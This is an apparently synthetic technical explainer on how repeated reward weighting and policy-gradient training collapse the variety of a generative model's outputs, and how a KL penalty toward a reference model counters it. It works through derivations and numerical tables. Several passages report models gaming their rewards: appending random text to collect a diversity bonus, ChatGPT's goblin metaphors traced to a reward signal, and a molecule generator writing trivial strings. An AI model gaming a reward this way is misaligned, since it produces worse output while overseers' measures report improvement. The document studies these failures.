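# Entropy collapse under repeated reward weighting of generative models, and regularisation toward a reference model

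## Generative models, rewards and the reference model

Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in a generative model's outputs during training, which leaves the model producing only a few outputs or just one. It is a known hazard of repeated reward weighting, a simple way to improve a model by sampling from it, scoring the samples, retraining it with the high scorers counting for more, and repeating. This raises the scores, but without some restraint it also concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which may not be good ones if the score only roughly measures what people want. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, most often the one that existed before the first round. Developers generally measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

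### Outputs as draws from a distribution

A generative model is a probability distribution over its possible outputs, together with a way of drawing from that distribution. Given the prompt "Name a colour", a language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), drawing each one at random from a distribution that depends on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. We can therefore treat a complete answer as a single output $x$ with probability $p(x)$, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) does. If $p(\text{blue})$ is 0.5, the model will answer "blue" about half the time over many draws.

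Images work the same way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks the image generator Midjourney for a "butterfly going to the bathroom" and gets back four pictures. Those are four draws from one distribution. Image models of the common kinds start from random noise and turn it gradually into a picture, so fresh noise yields a fresh picture. (Strictly, $p(x)$ is then a probability density.)

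The entropy of a model is the average of minus the log probability of its outputs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If "blue" and "green" are the only possible answers, the entropy at 50/50 is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.33 at 90/10, 0.06 at 99/1, and zero when the answer is always "blue". A hundred rewordings of one joke have high entropy but little of the variety that matters to a user, so that kind of diversity has to be measured separately.

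### Where the scores come from

A reward function assigns a number to each output, and is often itself a trained model. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained one on a dataset of 112,000 prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. On pairs held back from training, it picked the preferred response 75.48% of the time. Some of its errors come from noise in the human judgements. Korbak and colleagues cite two other projects in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. For images, *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the LAION aesthetic model, a small network that rates a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. A classifier's confidence that a picture shows a given object can also serve as the reward.

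Mathematics allows a firmer reward. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer checker, a program that returns 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. This reward is still narrow, because the program checks only the final answer.

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the gold reward is the standard that the proxy stands in for. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

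### One round of reward weighting

Reward weighting means retraining a model on its own samples, with each sample counted in proportion to a weight $w(x)$ that grows with its reward. One round of it goes as follows. Draw samples from the current model $p$. Compute each sample's weight. Then choose the new model $q$ that makes the weighted samples as probable as possible, which is to say that maximises

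$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\log q(x).$$

This is ordinary training on data, except that the data are the model's own outputs and some of them count more than others. A sum of this form is largest when $q$ is proportional to the factor in front of the logarithm, so a model flexible enough to represent any distribution ends the round at

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average weight and makes the probabilities add up to one. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive this update for general decision problems, and Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, derive it for image models. A common choice of weight is $w(x) = \exp(\tau r(x))$, with $\tau$ setting how sharply the weights favour high rewards.

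If "blue" has weight 3 and "green" has weight 1, one round changes a 50/50 model to 75/25 and lowers its entropy from 0.69 to 0.56. A single round can also raise entropy. If the model starts with "blue" at only 10%, the same weights lift it to 25%, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56. Concentration comes from repeating the round, for reasons the next section derives.

The procedure goes by several names. Reward-weighted regression fits the model to its own samples, weighting each by a positive transformation of its reward. Filtering is a cruder version with weights of one and zero. Dong and colleagues draw several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, retrain on the kept responses and repeat. The procedure can also arise without anyone designing it. Midjourney's users pick one image of four to enlarge, and a public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these picks, which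 developers may use to train later models. Ferbach and colleagues model the user as choosing each image with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and show that retraining on the choices is then a form of reward weighting. The weight approaches $e^{r(x)}$ as the number of candidates per choice grows, while with four candidates an image's probability can at most quadruple in a round.

### How policy-gradient training differs

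Policy-gradient methods, the mainstream of reinforcement learning for language models, skip the refitting. They treat the average reward as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$ and take small steps uphill along

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

A policy-gradient update changes each sample's log probability in proportion to its reward $r$. The first step of a reward-weighted refit has the same form, with the weight $w$ in place of $r$. The main practical difference is that a weight cannot be negative, whereas a policy-gradient reward can, in which case the update lowers the sample's probability. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, gives below-average samples negative rewards by subtracting the average reward of all the samples for the same prompt.

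The sign seems to matter for entropy. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with an improved form of filtering on two small language models. On the larger model, final average scores across three mathematics benchmarks were nearly equal, at 56.3% for GRPO and 56.1% for filtering, but entropy fell much faster under filtering. Filtering learned faster at first, but slowed after about a hundred iterations and was then overtaken. They attribute this to lost exploration, because a model with little entropy seldom produces a new line of reasoning. The performance gap was wider for images. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a clear advantage for a policy gradient over reward-weighted regression on every task it compared, including making pictures that compress well and pictures that the aesthetic model rates highly. Policy gradients can still collapse, because they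 maximise average reward, which is highest when only the best output remains.

### Distance from a reference model

The reference model, $p_0$ below, is the model that training is penalised for moving away from. It is usually a frozen copy of the pretrained model. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and it comes in two directions, depending on whose samples supply the average:

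$$\text{reverse: } \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \qquad\quad \text{forward: } \sum_x p_0(x)\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

Both are zero only when the models agree. Away from zero they can differ enormously. With a reference model that answers "blue" and "green" equally often:

| Trained model (blue / green) | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
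| 99 / 1 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the trained model collapses onto one, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats, a finite penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. The forward KL is infinite, so no finite reward can outweigh it, because the trained model never gives an answer that the reference model still produces. Reverse KL heavily penalises a trained model that often gives answers the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model says "green" once in a thousand answers and the trained model moves to 50/50, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats. Dong and colleagues choose the reverse direction because it discourages outputs that the original model would hardly ever produce.

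Most of the field uses reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that this is a mistake where diversity matters, because reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (it lets the model concentrate on one peak of the reference distribution), while forward KL is "mass-covering". These labels are standard, but they describe a tendency. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert warns that the usual intuition assumes a trained model with a single peak, and language models have many.

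The penalty enters the objective with a multiplier $\beta$, the penalty strength:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

Suppose "blue" earns a reward of 1, "green" earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the average reward by 0.40 and adds a penalty of 0.18, for a net gain of 0.22. Moving to 100/0 instead raises the average reward by 0.50 but adds a penalty of 0.35, for a net gain of 0.15. The penalised objective is therefore higher at 90/10 than at full collapse, and a later section derives the exact split that maximises it.

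### Early history

Reward weighting comes from robotics and learning theory. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) built on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton that treats positive rewards as if they were probabilities. They wanted robot arms to learn motor commands without dangerous jumps in behaviour, and they tested the method on simulated arms with three and seven joints. The penalty for departing from a pretrained model came from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for obeying rules of melody while a fixed copy of the original network supplied the reference probabilities. The share of notes in excessive repetitions fell from 63% to almost nothing. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original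 network gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. Jaques and others later applied the technique to dialogue under the name KL control. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues made it part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains against a learned model of human preferences. The penalty has since become somewhat less common. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models leave it out, as do those for the recent GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

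### Two different failures

Collapse sometimes happens because the model exploits a flaw in the reward, but a flawless reward can cause it too. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, so the top-scoring output really is the best one. Average reward is still highest when the model produces that output every time, because any probability left on the second-best output lowers it.

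A similar narrowing appears in tasks where programs can check answers exactly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave 128 graph-colouring problems, each with several valid solutions, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and drew eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but there were on average only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. Because this test used a finished model, it cannot show which stage of training caused the narrowing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the process in very simple models with a reward for valid outputs. For each of eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs rose toward 1 while entropy fell toward 0.

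Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution carries information about how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one. They grant that there is a case for collapsing to a single output when the user wants only the best one, as in translation. Collapse also makes it less useful to sample many candidate answers and choose among them, because eight copies of the same answer add little to one.

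Over-optimisation can happen even when outputs remain varied. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes training a model on school mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer and, to protect diversity, a bonus for responses that differed from one another. The model learned to collect the bonus by giving the correct answer and then appending random text, which made its outputs varied but worse. Scaling the bonus by how closely the response matched the prompt did not help, because the random text became superficially related to the prompt. The model did not append random text when a learned reward model judged the whole response.

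A milder case occurred publicly in ChatGPT, which began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal, used in training a "Nerdy" personality, that happened to favour creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them while accounting for 2.5% of responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Nobody published a measure of diversity for this episode, but the habit was plainly less severe than giving every user the same answer.

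The two failures, exploiting a flawed reward and collapsing onto the highest-scoring output, can also occur together, which is probably why people confuse them. When Jaques and colleagues moved from generating melodies to designing drug-like molecules, their model learned to score well by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long string of carbon atoms. They added penalties to the reward for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. The penalties dealt with these worthless molecules but did not reduce the pull toward whichever acceptable molecule scored best.

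## How repeated reward weighting concentrates probability

One round of reward weighting multiplies each output's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to one. The next round starts from there and multiplies by the same weights again, since an output earns the same reward whichever model produced it. Writing $p_N$ for the model after $N$ rounds, two rounds give $p_2 \propto w\,p_1 \propto w^2 p_0$, and in general

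$$p_N(x) = \frac{w(x)^N\,p_0(x)}{\sum_y w(y)^N\,p_0(y)}.$$

Fan and colleagues prove this by induction for flow-matching image models, which learn to turn random noise into images along smooth paths. Their proof assumes that the model fits the reweighted distribution perfectly in every round.

The exponent $N$ appears only because each round draws new samples from the previous round's model. Training indefinitely on one large batch from $p_0$ would instead converge to $w\,p_0/Z$. Fan and colleagues call this the offline setting and treat it as the first step of the online one.

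With exponential weights $w(x) = \exp(\tau r(x))$, the recursion is easiest to read as a statement about two outputs at a time. The normalising sum cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_N(x)}{p_N(y)} = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)} + N\tau\,\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

Each round adds $\tau$ times the reward gap between two outputs to the log odds of the higher-reward one. The starting probabilities contribute a constant, while the reward term grows without limit, so the higher-reward output eventually becomes more likely even if it started out much less likely. A smaller $\tau$ only delays this. The result depends on the product of $\tau$ and the number of rounds, so fifty rounds at $\tau = 1$ give the same distribution as ten rounds at $\tau = 5$.

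### Four outputs over fifty rounds

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt. A, B, C and D have starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The model's favourite answer is therefore the worst and its rarest answer is the best. With $\tau = 1$ the recursion gives:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
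| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.335 | 1.142 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.0% | 24.6% | 9.1% | 0.477 | 1.295 |
| 2 | 19.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 14.3% | 0.615 | 1.326 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 14.6% | 53.8% | 29.6% | 0.853 | 1.052 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 51.5% | 46.6% | 0.939 | 0.774 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.971 | 0.603 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.998 | 0.097 |

D, the rarest output at the start, ends up with almost all the probability. It overtakes A in round 3, B in round 4 and C in round 11, and it passes 99% in round 57. Starting out rarer delays this surprisingly little, because the number of rounds needed depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If D had started at one in a million, it would have overtaken C in round 120.

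C's share climbs to 56% in round 7 and then shrinks, although its reward never changes. A round raises an output's probability only if the output's weight exceeds the current average weight. That average keeps rising, and only the top-scoring output can never fall below it. C's reward of 0.9 gives it an above-average weight when most answers are A or B, but a below-average weight once nearly every answer is C or D.

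Entropy rises for two rounds before it falls, and it does not drop below its starting value until round 5. The reason is visible in the rate of change. For a small $\tau$, one round changes entropy by approximately

$$-\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\big(r(x),\,\log p(x)\big),$$

so entropy rises while the common outputs tend to be the low-scoring ones. In the example the covariance starts at −0.20, because A is both the commonest and the worst, and it has turned positive by round 2. A model that already favoured its best answers would lose entropy from the first round. Rising entropy early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the run will not collapse, since it may only mean that the model began with bad habits.

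### The limit and its assumptions

A lemma by Fan and colleagues gives the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Let $x^*$ be the output with the largest weight. Dividing every weight by $w(x^*)$ doesn't change the distribution after normalisation, but it gives $x^*$ a weight of 1 and every other output a weight below 1. As $N$ grows, the $N$th power of 1 remains 1 and the $N$th powers of the other weights shrink to zero, so the model converges to a distribution that always produces $x^*$ and has zero entropy.

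The argument holds only if $x^*$ is the only output with the top reward and $p_0(x^*)$ is above zero, because multiplying zero by a weight leaves zero. Under a continuous distribution over images, any single image has probability zero, so probability instead gathers in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the best image.

Real training most obviously breaks the assumption of perfect fitting, because a developer sees a finite batch rather than the whole distribution. If D has a probability of 5%, a batch of 20 samples contains no D about 36% of the time. A model that fitted such a batch exactly would never produce D again, and the process would then converge to C. Neural networks generalise from their samples and usually leave some probability on outputs they have not seen, so D is seldom lost completely. Finite batches do not prevent convergence, but they tend to make the process converge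 to the best output that the model keeps sampling. No realistic batch would reproduce the example in which D has a probability of one in a million.

The speed of concentration depends on the gap in reward between the best output and the runner-up. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of C against D by $e^{-0.1}$, a drop of about 10%. If C's reward had been 0.999, D would have taken 5,694 rounds to reach 99% probability. Few developers run close to that many rounds, so outputs with nearly equal rewards can coexist throughout a real training run, even though in theory all but one eventually disappear.

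### When people choose the samples

The same mathematics applies when users pick their favourite images and developers train on the picks. Under the choice rule of Ferbach and colleagues, a many-option version of the standard Bradley–Terry model, a user picks among $K$ independent samples with probability proportional to $w = e^{r}$. A new model that fits the picks perfectly has $p_{N+1}(x) = p_N(x)\,H_N(x)$, where the multiplier is

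$$H_N(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{\tfrac{1}{K}\big(w(x)+w(y_2)+\dots+w(y_K)\big)}\right],$$

with the rivals $y_2,\dots,y_K$ drawn at random from $p_N$. The multiplier compares an output with the rivals it is likely to face, and its ceiling of $K$ means that a small number of candidates slows the concentration. If users chose between pairs in the four-output example, D would go from 5% to 6.6% in the first round instead of 9.1%. With many candidates the denominator settles down to the model's average weight, which brings back exact reward weighting.

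Because $H_N$ depends on the current model, there is no simple formula with a power of $N$, and Ferbach and colleagues need a different argument to find the limit. They track the average of $e^{r}$, and show that each round raises it by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{N+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_N}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

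where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The proof looks at one set of $K$ candidates. A user who picked blindly would get the plain average of their $e^{r}$ values. A user who favours high rewards gets more, and the excess is a sum of squared differences between pairs of candidates, divided by $K$ times their total. Averaged over many draws, squared differences between pairs become twice the variance. In the four-output example with pairwise choices, the formula guarantees a first-round rise of 0.063 in the average of $e^{r}$, and the true rise is 0.101.

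When a round weights the model's outputs exactly by $w$, the new average of $w$ is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[w] + \mathrm{Var}[w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. The average therefore rises by $\mathrm{Var}[w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, so a round can improve the model only to the extent that its outputs differ in reward.

The average of $e^{r}$ rises each round in proportion to the variance, but it cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain is finite and the variance must fall to zero. This argument alone does not rule out stalling at a lower reward where all outputs score alike. Ferbach and colleagues rule it out by showing that the probability of an output near the top reward never falls from one round to the next. While the average is well below $e^{r_*}$, these near-best outputs keep the variance above a fixed floor, so the average must keep rising.

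Curation therefore leaves a distribution unchanged only if all of its outputs have the same reward.

### What happens when outputs tie

The lemma about a single best output excludes ties, but many rewards produce them. An answer checker gives every correct solution the same score. For this case Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the starting distribution restricted to the best-scoring outputs and rescaled:

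$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(r = r_*)}\ \text{ if } r(x) = r_*, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $P_0(r = r_*)$ is the probability that the starting model produces a top-scoring output, which the theorem requires to be above zero.

Ties preserve some entropy because the multiplier depends on an output only through its reward. Two outputs with equal rewards get the same multiplier in every round, so the ratio between their probabilities never moves. If C in the example had earned 1.0 like D, the two would have kept their starting odds of three to one. The model would have ended at 75% C and 25% D, with an entropy of 0.56 nats instead of zero. For a checker that scores answers as right or wrong, the limit is the original model with its wrong answers deleted, which could be as varied as the correct answers were to begin with. (Real training often narrows among tied outputs as well, for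 reasons that this idealised calculation leaves out.)

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the limit is unstable under small changes to the reward. In the tied example, C and D both have a reward of 1.0 and the limit is 75/25. Raising the reward of either one by 0.001 changes the limit to that output every time. A learned reward model outputs a decimal number, so it will almost never give two different answers exactly the same score, and the theoretical limit under such a reward is nearly always a single output. Tiny errors in the reward then determine which output that is, although a difference of 0.001 would take thousands of rounds to matter.

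### An image model that learned to make only airplanes

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of which is airplanes. They trained a flow-matching model on its 50,000 training images, then ran ten rounds of retraining. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, simulated users kept 2,500 by the choice rule above, and the model retrained on those. The reward for an image was five times the probability that it showed an airplane, as estimated by a separate classifier with 92.39% accuracy on test images.

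The average reward rose in every round, and the model collapsed to the airplane class. Reward weighting multiplied the probability of airplane pictures by a factor above one. Because probabilities must sum to one, the other nine classes dwindled, even though no step explicitly suppressed them.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match, got much worse. Precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, improved. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the FID's deterioration to the lopsided classes rather than to worse pictures, and point out that it levelled off at the same time as the share of airplanes. Checking the images one by one would probably not have revealed the problem.

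In the experiment, the model collapsed onto one class rather than one picture, which is roughly what the theory predicts for ten rounds. A good classifier gives many different airplanes a probability close to 1, and reweighting takes many rounds to separate outputs with nearly equal rewards. In a toy problem with points scattered around eight centres, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded closeness to one centre but gave every point within a certain radius of it the same reward, to keep the model from shrinking to a single point. Within five rounds the model had stopped generating points around the other seven centres.

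A second CIFAR-10 run seems more worrying because a developer checking its reward would have found no explicit preference for any class. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it scored as most likely. Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, so this was not a neutral measure of how clear a picture is. The class proportions grew steadily more unequal during training, with similar curves in three independent runs.

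### Disagreement and noise in the reward

Zhao and colleagues tested mathematically whether users with different tastes would keep the model varied. They added random noise to each user's reward to represent both differences between people and the inconsistency of one person. The limit has the same form as before, except that $e^{r(x)}$ is replaced by its average over the noise, $Q(x) = \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}]$. The model converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest $Q$. For a finite number of candidates, the proof requires the noise to have the same distribution for every output. Users' disagreements average out within each round, so the process maximises a single score, $Q$, and a style that a minority prefers does not keep a proportionate share of the outputs.

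When the number of candidates is very large, the result also covers noise that differs from output to output, and the winner can then have a lower average reward than another output. Suppose everyone gives one picture a reward of 1, while half of users give a second picture 1.9 and the other half give it −0.1. The second picture has the lower average reward, 0.9 against 1. But exponential weighting counts an enthusiastic user far more than a lukewarm one, so the second picture's average of $e^{r}$ is higher, 3.80 against 2.72, and it takes over.

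Štrupl and colleagues found the same problem in reward-weighted regression. In their counterexample, one action always earns a reward of 1. Another earns 0 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. With weights of $3^{r}$, the first action has weight 3 and the second has an average weight of 11/3, so repeated weighting converges to the second action even though its average reward is lower. The counterexample contradicts a claim by Peters and Schaal that such transformations leave the best action unchanged. The problem disappears if each output has one fixed reward, as it does with a frozen reward model or a deterministic answer checker, because the exponential then preserves the ranking of outputs by reward.

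### Why reaching the optimum means losing diversity

Štrupl and colleagues approach the recursion from reinforcement learning, where convergence is desirable. Dayan and Hinton had shown in 1997 that this kind of update never lowers average reward. Štrupl and colleagues proved that it also eventually reaches the best possible behaviour, which had been an open question.

Their setting is more general than a model that emits one output and receives one score. An agent passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each, according to a policy $\pi$ that gives the probability of every action. The weight on an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its current policy. (This $Q$ is unrelated to the average over users above.) One round gives

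$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{V^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions.

For a language model, the states are unfinished answers and the actions are tokens. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, the $Q$ of a token equals the $V$ of the longer answer it creates. Multiplying the updated token probabilities along a whole answer then cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the answer's old probability times its reward divided by the average reward. Weighting token by token is therefore equivalent to weighting whole answers.

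In general the weights change from round to round, because an action becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at what comes after it. The proof first shows that no state's expected reward ever falls, and that it rises strictly wherever the current policy's actions differ in value, much as in the variance formula above. Expected rewards are also bounded, so they converge. Once they are close to their limits, the value of each clearly inferior action stays below some fixed fraction $\alpha < 1$ of the best action's value, so its probability relative to the best action's shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^N$. All the probability ends up on the best actions, but the theorem does not determine how it is divided among tied actions or guarantee that the division converges.

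The theorem requires positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. It also assumes an exact update. Štrupl and colleagues expect an update approximated by a neural network to reach a local optimum at best. They use the reward itself as the weight, so if some rewards are negative the user must first add a constant, which slows convergence. In the four-output example, weights of $r + 1$ would reduce C's odds against D by 5% a round, and weights of $r + 10$ by less than 1%. With exponential weights, an added constant cancels out.

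Convergence to the optimum in this theorem is what Fan and colleagues call policy collapse. The two groups judge it differently because a robot arm needs one good command for each situation, while a person who asks an image generator for ten butterflies wants ten different ones.

A short calculation shows that the two cannot come apart. The shortfall between the average reward and the best reward is

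$$r_* - \mathbb{E}_p[r] = \sum_x p(x)\,\big(r_* - r(x)\big).$$

Every term is zero or positive, so if the sum is at most $\delta$, outputs whose rewards fall short of the best by $g$ or more have a combined probability of at most $\delta/g$. After 50 rounds of the example, the shortfall is 0.00198 and the next-best reward is 0.1 below D's, so A, B and C together have at most 1.98% of the probability. The same limit applies to any training method that brings the average reward to 0.998, including policy gradients and filtering. At the optimum, a model can be diverse only among outputs that tie for the best reward.

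Keeping more variety therefore means accepting a lower average reward, and the simplest way to keep it is to stop early. In the example, later rounds lose more entropy for each unit of reward gained. Between rounds 2 and 10, mean reward rises by 0.324 and entropy falls by 0.552 nats. Between rounds 10 and 50, reward rises by only 0.059 while entropy falls by a further 0.677 nats. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, when the number of candidates is large, stopping after $N$ rounds gives exactly the distribution that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/N$. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, from 0.1 at ten rounds to 0.02 at fifty.

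## Why training also narrows among equally good outputs

Under exact reweighting, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward never changes. Training against an answer checker should therefore produce the original model minus its wrong answers. Trained models are often much narrower than that, as in the graph-colouring test, where eight correct answers to a problem were usually the same colouring. This is at least partly because real training uses a finite number of samples and usually takes small gradient steps instead of refitting the model completely.

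### Drift from finite samples

Suppose two tied outputs, C and D, hold all the probability, with shares $p$ and $1-p$. Each round draws $n$ samples and refits the model to them exactly, so C's new share $p'$ is the fraction of samples that are C. This fraction has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$, so it usually differs slightly from $p$ in any one round. The next round starts from $p'$, and nothing corrects the difference.

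A convenient measure of variety here is $2p(1-p)$, the probability that two independent answers differ. Its expected value after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[2p'(1-p')] = 2\Big(p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big) = 2p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

With $n = 64$, each round reduces the expected variety by 1.6%, leaving about 21% after 100 rounds. In a single run, the shares drift at random until every sample in some round is the same output, after which the other output can't return. From a 50/50 start, this takes roughly 90 rounds on average. The chance that an output takes over equals its starting share, so if C starts at 75%, it takes over in three runs out of four. Averaged over many runs, the shares are still 75/25, as they would be under exact reweighting, but each finished run produces only one output.

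Biologists call this process genetic drift. The version above is the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. The lecture notes *Population genetics* (2024) explain the chances of winning: without selection, every copy of a gene present at the start is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over. *Structural Drift* (2010) applied the idea to chains of learners, and *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) connected it to language and image models that retrain on their own samples.

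The most direct test is in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), which shows that refitting to $n$ samples is exactly the Wright–Fisher process and measures how far neural networks depart from it. Two small sequence generators lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items that were not in their training data. An image autoencoder lost variety faster, because it favoured its most common kinds of image. Trained only on its own output, it went from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations. These experiments used no reward, so the narrowing cannot have come from selection.

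The 21% figure is an illustration, and it probably overstates drift in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a model moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sampled shares, the expected loss of variety per round falls from $1/n$ to $\alpha^2/n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 64$, about 98% of the expected variety remains after 100 rounds. But drift also makes equally probable outputs slightly unequal, and gradient ascent then widens the difference.

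### Gradient ascent favours the commoner output

Consider a model that simply stores one adjustable number, a logit $z_i$, for each output, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$ be the mean reward. Raising $z_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and decreases every other $p_k$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. The effect on mean reward is therefore

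$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{k\neq i} p_i p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate. The log ratio of two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, so if outputs 1 and 2 both have reward $r$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)\,(r - \bar r).$$

While the mean reward is below $r$, the more common of two tied outputs gains probability relative to the other. The update includes the factor $p_i$ because an output is reinforced each time the model samples it, and the model samples common outputs more often. A reward-weighted refit initially favors the more common output for the same reason. If the refit runs to completion, later steps undo this bias and restore the old ratio between tied outputs. If a developer takes only a few gradient steps per round, some of the bias remains.

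Take one wrong answer with reward 0 and two correct ones with reward 1. Following the gradient exactly gives:

| Training time | Commoner correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 62.3% | 27.7% | 10.0% |
| 66 | 81.9% | 17.1% | 1.0% |
| 563 | 92.7% | 7.2% | 0.1% |

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Exact reweighting would have ended at 60% and 40%. Under gradient ascent, the rarer correct answer first gains probability from the wrong answer, then loses probability. The shift slows because $r - \bar r$ approaches zero as errors disappear, and each tenfold cut in the error rate takes roughly eight times as much training. With unlimited training, the more common correct answer still ends up with all the probability, but a run that stops at 99% accuracy keeps a fair amount of the rarer one.

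In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general form of this equation, for outputs with any rewards. They conclude that collapse is inevitable under average-reward maximisation, with probability ratios growing exponentially. That conclusion is too strong for tied outputs, because in their own equation the effect that drives those outputs' probabilities apart weakens as the mean reward rises. They also describe the result as independent of entropy bonuses and KL penalties, but only "as long as the objective remains expected return", and adding either one changes both the objective and the equation.

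The factor $p_i$ can also slow the growth of a rare output that is better than the rest. In the four-output example, where D is the rarest and best answer, the first gradient step raises C's logit by 0.085, B's by 0.050 and D's by only 0.033 (times the learning rate). D therefore becomes less likely relative to B and C, which are both worse answers. Under reward weighting, D becomes more likely relative to every other answer from the first round.

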